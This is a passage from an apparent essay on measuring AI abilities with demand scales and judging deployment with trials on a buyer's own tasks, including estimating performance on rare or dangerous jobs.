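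The demand scales are promising here because the abilities they measure aren't capped at 100 percent, as benchmark scores are. Using these scales, Zhou and colleagues found that the largest Llama and DeepSeek models they tested were only slightly more able than the second largest. Repeated testing also needn't be very expensive. A reduced battery of 6,179 items gave similar profiles, and *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose small subsets of benchmarks.

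Deciding whether to deploy a system requires the most evidence. The buyer needs predictions with realistic probabilities for its own work and conditions, since a mistake in a hospital does more harm than one in a marketing draft. A trial on the buyer's own jobs is a strong alternative to the profile. If a system succeeds at about 80 percent of those jobs, a trial with 100 typical ones will estimate that rate to within about eight points, without any theory of cognitive faculties.

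A profile could still help with jobs that are too rare or too dangerous to try out. A firm might have no record of how a system handles a chemical leak, but it could estimate what the job demands and compare that with the system's abilities. Wrong predictions about such jobs would also do the most harm, so the firm would first want to see the method succeed on other rare jobs whose results it could check.
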